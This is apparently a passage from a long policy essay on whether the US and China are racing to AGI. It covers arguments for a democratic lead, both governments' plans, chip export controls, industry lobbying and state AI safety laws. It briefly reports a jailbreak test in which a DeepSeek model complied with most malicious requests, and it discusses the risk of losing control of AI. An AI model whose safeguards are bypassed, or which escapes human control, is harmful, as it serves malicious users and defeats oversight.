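Amodei thinks of powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. With 100 million of these geniuses, a government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He suggests that even a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Ding's main objection is that general-purpose technologies change national power slowly. He studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects came through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's source concerns the war in Ukraine, and that much evidence shows people have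 overhyped AI in drones.

Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America. China has giant cloud computing companies such as Alibaba Cloud, but its businesses have adopted the technology at half the American rate. Anthropic agrees with Ding that adoption matters, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. They disagree about which country would adopt AI faster, and Ding offers better evidence than Anthropic does, though cloud computing is an imperfect guide to AI.

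Supporters of the premise can reply that AI is different because it could do much of the work of its own adoption. Ding considers this argument in the newsletter and cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Some early friction in one small team is weak support for a forecast about decades. A reader commented on the newsletter that Ding had barely considered that AI might quickly improve itself.

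Ding's comparison of AI with electricity seems weakest for cyberattacks, which need no new factories or retrained army. It seems stronger for drones, logistics and weapons production, where a government has to build things and reorganise people. AI could therefore give a country a sudden advantage in hacking long before it could help that country conquer another country.

Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that AI would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Amodei admits that the deterrent might hold, but says the stakes are too high to rely on it. His concession weakens the premise from "AI will give decisive power" to "AI might". The weaker premise still justifies precautions against China, but a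 critic can use the same reasoning to justify precautions against losing control of AI, and the two may conflict.

### Would an authoritarian state abuse it?

Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could remove that limit. China has already used AI to monitor and repress Uyghurs, which is good evidence that its government would use stronger AI for repression at home.

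There is less evidence that the CCP would use AI to dominate other countries. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls Amodei's reasoning strange, because he concedes that the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI are the Chinese themselves. A government can be brutal at home without trying to rule the world. Amodei could reply that AI-enabled dictatorship is terrible even within one country's borders. He fears a world divided into spheres, each with a government that its people could never overthrow.

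But that reply leaves open how an American lead would help people in China. A lead of 12 to 24 months would only delay stronger surveillance tools there. Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies could use superior AI to get uncensored information to people under dictatorships. Ding is sceptical of a related idea, that Chinese success in AI would entrench repression around the world. He compares it to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy, which also overestimated how much technology changes politics.

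Democracies might abuse decisive power too. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Amodei takes this danger seriously and says some of the safeguards that normally protect citizens are already eroding in some democracies. He proposes strict limits on what governments may do with AI. In effect, he concedes that a democratic lead is desirable only if the leading country stays democratic. Many shorter statements of the argument assume that it will.

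### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could "cash in" part of its lead on safety work if necessary, and use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Amodei similarly calls a lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that close competition makes both companies and governments reluctant to take precautions. It also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 top AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common method of bypassing safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

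Critics reply that trying to win a lead could itself cause a disaster. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three dangers of a race to superintelligence: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI.

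Anthropic has a good reply, at least for the next few years, to the concern that the United States might lose the race. It cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei will produce chips with only 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But Anthropic also says that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage. It blames loopholes in the export controls, and nobody yet knows whether closing them would widen the gap to one or two years.

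A race might also lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues do not think this is the most likely outcome, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They worry more about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The danger of war also creates a problem for supporters of an American lead, because the more decisive they say AI will be, the more reason they give China to stop America from getting it.

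Loss of control is the most direct challenge to the premise. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing shortens the time available for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They quote a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, one of the paper's three authors, had taken out the newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" only weeks before the paper appeared.

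Amodei has a better answer to this than Aschenbrenner did. He says democracies should gain their lead mainly by slowing China down with controls on chips and chipmaking tools, so that democracies don't have to go as fast as possible themselves. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic because nobody could make authoritarian countries comply. He still acknowledges a tension between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of autocracies. Ding accepts that chip controls might be worthwhile, but says they make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to engage when America is far ahead. Neither offers much evidence on this point, though it matters a great deal to the argument.

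A secure national lead would not by itself give any company time to be careful. If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI or Google could overtake it within months, however far behind China was. A country can use its lead to improve safety only if something stops its own companies from racing one another. Rendall and colleagues therefore criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the American government would prioritise safety.

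Amodei recognises the problem and wants common rules for all companies in democratic countries. In 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block dangerous releases. In January of that year he had complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both tighter chip controls and modest regulation. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI also asked the government to protect America's lead, but it wanted cooperation on safety to be voluntary and did not propose using any of the lead to slow down.

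## How governments describe it, and what China's plans show

American officials have described AI as a contest with China since the late 2010s, but their definition of winning has changed. China's published plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy and making its own chips. They contain little about reaching AGI first, although some Chinese companies openly aim to build it.

### American official language since 2021

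In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members came from industry, universities and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. When the commission published its final report in March 2021, Schmidt and Work warned in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was not ready to "defend or compete in the AI era". They considered China America's equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and wrote that America had to win. They also called the contest a "values competition", because China used AI for surveillance and repression. Their letter discusses weapons, chips, talent and research funding, and does not mention AGI.

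The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still wanted to work with China. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it listed two prerequisites for winning: White House leadership and principles for continuing to cooperate with competitors. It recommended regular high-level talks with China on new technologies, and preferred "targeted disentanglement" of the two countries' technology industries to a complete break.

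The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. According to Transformer, key officials later came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. ChatGPT did much to spread this belief, but its release cannot have prompted the controls because it came a month after them. Biden did not conclude that a race required dropping safety rules. In October 2023 he ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

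Three days after that agreement, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to America's secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The commission's definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. All 12 members approved the report.

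The practical proposals were less dramatic than the project's name. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would put their orders ahead of others. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that America needed to be the "first mover". In the recommendation itself, the commission did not claim that China had its own AGI programme.

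The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race, but with a different goal. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares the contest to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. The administration wanted America's allies to build on American chips, models and applications. The plan's introduction does not mention AGI, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Transformer, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Trump did use the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, but for the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research.

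Both administrations treated China as the main rival and kept some controls on chips, which date from Trump's first term. They differed more over regulation at home. The Action Plan praised Trump for cancelling Biden's "dangerous actions" on AI and told agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It also promised research on how models work internally and how to control them, and called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Belief in a race accompanied safety reporting under Biden and deregulation under Trump, so race language alone probably doesn't determine how strictly a government regulates its companies.

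The US attitude to cooperation also changed. The 2021 commission treated talks with China as part of winning, whereas the Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Still, the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites.

The commission that proposed the AGI project has since emphasised other technologies. Its 2025 report called for a large quantum computing initiative, arguing that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By August 2026 Kuiken, now its vice chair, was calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).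 That article, from a nationalist Chinese news site, draws on Reuters and accuses the commission of hype. The commission may have been following events, but it described each of these technologies as a race to win.

### What China's plans aim for

The best and oldest documentary evidence that China is racing to lead in AI is the 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet. In it, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and wrote in the opening lines about building a "first-mover advantage". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted those words in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation, alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world.

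China's later plans focus more on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI+ initiative, a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the document. Transformer also cites an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The article is good evidence of how the government wants Chinese officials and businesses to think about AI, but not of what its leaders believe in private.

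AGI does appear in some official texts. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing general AI and guard against its risks. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a level of capability to reach.

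The government uses much stronger language about chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the same five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. He described China's effort to build its own chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like". So China does have a crash programme to make chips without foreign help.

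Chan also explains how that programme came about. China had been building a chip industry since the 1990s and in 2014 set a goal of leading the world in it by 2030, but self-sufficiency became a priority for the whole party and state because of American controls, first under Trump and then under Biden. This is one of the clearest examples of racing dynamics between the two governments, because America acted to protect its lead and China sped up in response. But China was responding to the loss of chips and machines, and would probably have done so even if American officials had never called AI a race.

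### China's offers to cooperate and its new export rules

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. He called for international cooperation on safety and technical standards, warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In February 2025, Chinese AI experts had launched a counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes.

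Offers like these are easy to make, and China would gain from them. A country that is behind benefits from rules that restrain the leader and give others access to its technology, and an organisation based in Shanghai would increase China's influence over standards. The offers could still be sincere, but other governments have done little to find out. In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research centre, on a trade blacklist.

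The export controls China proposed on 16 October 2026 are harder to reconcile with its statements about sharing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* page lists them as a "new tool" in the technology competition. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

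The draft suggests that Beijing now sees some AI technology as a strategic asset, as Washington does, because a government that thought of AI only as a kind of electricity would have little reason to restrict its export. But the exemption for public technology protects China's policy of spreading its models around the world, so the draft does not show that China has switched to racing for AGI.

### Money and computing power

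Most leading American developers expect AGI to require enormous amounts of computing power, and China is spending far less on it. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for the four American companies. The gap is also wide among model developers. According to Transformer, China's Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

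China has made faster progress in replacing foreign chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41 percent, and Huawei had about half of that share. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects large numbers of them into clusters, which need more electricity for the same work.

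These figures show that China is badly placed to win a contest of computing power, but they are weaker evidence that it does not want to win one, because export controls and a shortage of capital limit what Chinese companies can buy. How the government uses the chips it has is better evidence of what it wants. A state racing to AGI would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two projects, and Transformer found no concerted move to do this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe policies that instead increase the supply of computing power to both large and small firms.

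### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the story of a US-China AI race in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He mainly argues that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", while the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He writes that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards" remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes several passages from his paper.

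His claim is about China's intentions, and he does not deny that AI could become decisive or that the leader could then keep its advantage indefinitely. In their article, he and Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that it is unclear whether the country's leaders even want AGI as Americans define it. Transformer adds that several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes that has less reason to spend everything on bigger language models.

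Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the fiction is dangerous for two reasons. The first is the corner-cutting on safety that he and Cave warned of in 2018. The second is that officials disagree about what the race is for. Some want superintelligence and permanent dominance, while others consider that a fantasy and want their country to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. Both groups can support the same policies without noticing that they disagree. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do.

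Chan's testimony supports the factual part of this argument. He told Congress that AGI "is not" the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He says China is running other races, in efficiency, adoption and robotics. His testimony is especially useful because he does not oppose competition with China, and he wants America to keep its lead and continue restricting cutting-edge chips.

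The U.S.-China commission's own researchers have made a similar shift. In the commission's *Two Loops* (2026), they argue that China's factories produce industrial data that American companies cannot easily get, so China might gain an advantage even if controls on the chips used to train models succeed. They still describe a serious threat to American leadership, but one that does not depend on China reaching AGI first.

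### Evidence on the other side

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to AGI, including statements by leaders of its AI companies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would come within our lifetimes. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main objective in February 2025, and that September he described it as only a step towards superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba with Meta among the established companies pursuing superintelligence. Chinese companies are therefore in the race too, though with less money and several months behind, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go too far when they write that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies".

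A company's ambitions may differ from its government's, but the Chinese state can influence private companies in ways that Washington usually cannot. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned not to travel to America, partly because someone there might pressure them for confidential information. Such warnings would suggest that the government thinks these people know something valuable. However, it does not provide large-scale support for building AGI in particular.

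China's military programmes are stronger evidence against the view that the whole rivalry is imaginary. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report on Chinese models to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Armies can use drones, targeting software and hacking tools that fall far short of AGI, so a state that wants them is a military competitor whatever its views on superintelligence.

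In the same report, the committee called China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to give models away, because free models attract users who would not pay a less famous developer. American officials also see a strategic benefit in releasing open models. The Action Plan says that these models have "geostrategic value" and that the leading ones should be American.

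Another House committee argued in November 2026 that Beijing wants control of "the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). The stack runs from chips to finished products. China's own plans support this claim, but a country that feared losing access to foreign chips would also want the whole stack.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He points to the lack of regulation and of any arms control agreement. His argument would hold even if China had never mentioned AGI. An essay for the Lowy Institute takes a position between his and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. It argues that Chinese companies would probably follow closely if an American one built superintelligence, so America might not keep a monopoly, but it rejects the idea of a race with a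 clear end point.

Published plans may also leave out secret work. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project until it had used the bomb, and China could have an AGI programme that it does not mention. A very large one would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers. A smaller project inside an existing company would be much harder to detect. China's leaders could also change their minds quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025, before the latest five-year plan and the draft export rules, and claimed only that China was "not presently" racing to AGI.

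The published evidence suggests that China is competing hard for industrial leadership, independence in chips and military uses of AI, but has no state crash programme for AGI. The Action Plan therefore describes the rivalry more accurately than the commission's 2024 report, even though the plan's tone is more aggressive. China is openly competing over markets, standards and supply chains. The evidence that it is racing America to AGI is much weaker, although that claim provides the strongest argument for hurrying.

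### Sovereign AI in Europe and India

Most other governments have no realistic chance of leading the world in AI. They tend to talk about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without depending entirely on foreign companies.

The British investor Ian Hogarth anticipated much of this in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics, in which governments would support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. He thought Britain should perhaps have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, and raised the possibility of buying it back. But he hoped this nationalist period would give way to cooperation, with AI as a global public good. In 2023 he wrote in the Financial Times that the world had to slow down "the race to God-like AI". Two months later, the British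 government chose him to lead a taskforce through which Britain built up national expertise in AI, partly for the sake of safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models.

| Government | Main programme | What it wants to control | What it still needs from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025), with a Sovereign AI Unit of up to £500 million | A stake in frontier AI; to be an AI "maker" rather than a "taker" | American chips and data centre investment |
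| France | €109 billion of mostly private investment, announced in 2025 | Data centres on French soil and a national champion, Mistral AI | Emirati and Canadian money, American chips |
| European Union | InvestAI (2025), which aims to raise €200 billion | Large shared computing centres called "AI gigafactories" | American chips |
| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024), about $1.2 billion | Models trained in India for Indian languages | American chips |

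Sovereign-AI language is nationalist but not necessarily race framing, because several countries can become less dependent at the same time without any of them losing. But politicians often mix the two. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the AI race was far from over and global leadership was still open. Emmanuel Macron compared France's investment plan to Stargate, the American data centre project led by OpenAI.

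Sovereign AI programmes also conflict with American policy. The White House wants its allies to build on American technology, but many of them want sovereign AI so that they depend less on that technology. For now they are mostly buying Nvidia's chips, so America benefits from the programmes and can still cut off the supply.

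## Who uses the race argument and what policies they seek

The evidence that China is racing America to AGI is weak, but many people in Washington repeat the claim. Researchers have studied who spreads it by counting phrases in news articles and following it through hearings, lobbying campaigns and laws.

### Race language in the news

Two early counts come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. One, *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019 for a "competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. The frame covered arms races, "Sputnik moments" and a "battle for talent". *Mainframes* then sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or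 criticise the frame itself.

Most uses of the race frame were explanatory. Uses meant to urge action or to criticize were becoming more common, and appeared more in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. The Americans who used the frame to urge action came mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Those abroad who did so were mostly the French and Russian governments. The articles were all in English, so they would have left out most of what Chinese officials told their own public. As a share of AI articles, the frame peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan to lead the world in AI, so the early race talk can't have been a response to that plan.

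*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample of 7.9 million articles, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers counted the competition frame when AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "rivalry", "battle" or "arms race". They ran similar searches for killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common frame, with 1,702 occurrences, followed by unemployment with 688. But only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020 used the competition frame, and more than 95 percent of all the AI articles used none of the four.

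Those 1,702 occurrences include a lot besides talk of a race with China. PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, used the frame 380 times, more than any other source. It and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about 30 percent of the total. A press release claiming that a company's AI gives customers a "strategic advantage" could have matched the search, so much of the competitive language from companies was probably about ordinary business.

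Imbrie and colleagues suggested that a hardening of foreign policy debate between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to general audiences, which could make it harder to cooperate on AI standards and safety testing. Article counts can't show whether either idea is right, and the data end two years before ChatGPT's release.

### Hearings, antitrust and privacy

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, comes closer to showing that politicians took up the argument from companies. Under the theme "AI Nationalism", it describes how industry witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values and several senators then made the same connection. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting China's regulations.

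The senators may not have gotten this idea from the witnesses, though. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had told Congress in 2021 that the contest with China was about values. Witnesses also testify before most of the questioning, so who raised the idea first partly reflects the format of hearings.

Technology companies were citing competition with China to oppose regulation years before AGI became a common topic in politics. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (AI Now Institute, 2023) describes how companies used this argument in disputes over antitrust and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". At the hearing, he warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a lobby group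 whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills then before the House threatened national security. Twelve former senior defence officials made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, and Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited the "global race with China" in opposing a federal privacy bill.

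Congress passed neither the antitrust package nor the privacy bill, though most bills fail. The Biden administration explicitly rejected the antitrust version of the argument in its July 2021 order on competition, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition rather than tolerance of monopolies at home. The argument also relied on a doubtful view of China, which was then enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent and strengthening its own data protection rules.

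### Two studies of race talk as a lobbying tool

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, updates this history by tracing how technology companies used the China race to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's article about the findings does not independently confirm them, because one of the paper's authors wrote it and another is Transformer's editor. Transformer discloses this, and also that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded some of the think tanks in the story. The article's quotations come mostly from public statements, which anyone can check, but the authors chose which cases to include.

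One of their cases is military spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was spending three times more than America on AI, and Palantir gave similar warnings. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang's testimony can't have won Scale that deal, because it came the year after. Earlier warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon also had ordinary reasons to buy software.

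Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the reasoning behind such requests in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that moving faster without regulation makes the country safer overall.

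Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a few months of extra speed gains America little, while the country remains without the safety rules it gave up. A supporter of the race could read the same figures as proof that even a short delay could lose America its lead. Which reading is right depends on whether a small lead at the right moment could become permanent, which was the main dispute over the democratic-lead argument.

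Abiri's evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Much of it comes from environmental regulation, where studies have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and AI companies may not respond to rules as car makers do. He also argues that the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. That is plausible, but those companies and politicians may also sincerely believe it.

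### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

The best evidence that someone used a false claim about China to ask for money comes from a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Beginning in 2017, Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

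All of these accounts come from the same New Yorker article, and the official's remark is a judgement about Altman's motives. Altman may have believed a rumour. China did announce large AI ambitions in 2017, so any exaggeration had some factual basis.

The claim doesn't seem to have worked. OpenAI got its billions mainly from private investors such as Microsoft. The officials asked for evidence and at least one checked, which is a reason not to assume governments believe whatever companies tell them about China.

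### Tighter and looser chip controls

The race argument has had its clearest policy successes in export controls, though companies have used it to argue both for and against them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The department added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

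Sullivan's speech suggests that the officials responsible for the October rules believed in the race, though it probably didn't cause the rules, since they must already have been drafting them. Axios found the same belief in private, reporting in January 2025 that all its background conversations with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then in 2021 and 2022 came to focus on China getting to AGI first.

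Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. CSET therefore employed both people who warned about arms-race language and people who helped write the main policy of the race. The officials could have brought the race argument into government, but an administration already worried about China could equally have hired people who shared its concerns.

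Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both cite the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants stricter export controls on chips so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stricter controls.

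Think tanks divide in the same way. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls computing power China's main "chokepoint in the AI race". R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that trying to hold China back will not be enough and America has to spread its technology abroad.

Commercial interest predicts the companies' positions fairly well. Nvidia loses customers under US export controls. Licensing requirements on the H20, a chip it designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", which gives it more governments to sell to. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so the controls hurt its rivals. AI Now Institute calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for the industry, because it brought companies government support but closed a huge market to firms such as Nvidia and Oracle.

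Under Trump, policy moved towards Nvidia's position and made exports the priority (Phenomenal World, 2025). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to China if it paid a 25 percent fee on sales (Babic and Wong, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren was among the many critics who accused him of selling out national security. A government that thought these chips would decide a race to AGI would be unlikely to sell them for a share of the revenue.

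Supporters of stricter export controls continued to pursue them in Congress. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that their chips are still in authorised locations.

Chip policy seems to depend more on what officials think winning the AI race means, and on which companies they listen to, than on whether they believe there is a race.

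### SB 1047 and the state laws that passed

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His veto message objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

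Newsom may have had reasons he didn't give, and the companies had made many arguments besides the one about China. The legislators are better evidence, since the website's campaign targeted them and failed to persuade enough of them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill even while making the race argument for chip controls. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says that New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier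 developers, starting in 2028.

These laws count against the claim that warnings about China defeat any safety rule. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but that has not worked as well in state capitals. The industry may still have influenced the laws' content. The companies lost the vote on SB 53, but it relies mainly on disclosure and omits SB 1047's testing requirement, the rule they had fought hardest. It is hard to tell how much the warnings about China contributed, because the companies also complained about costs, legal liability and harm to small developers.

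### Preemption

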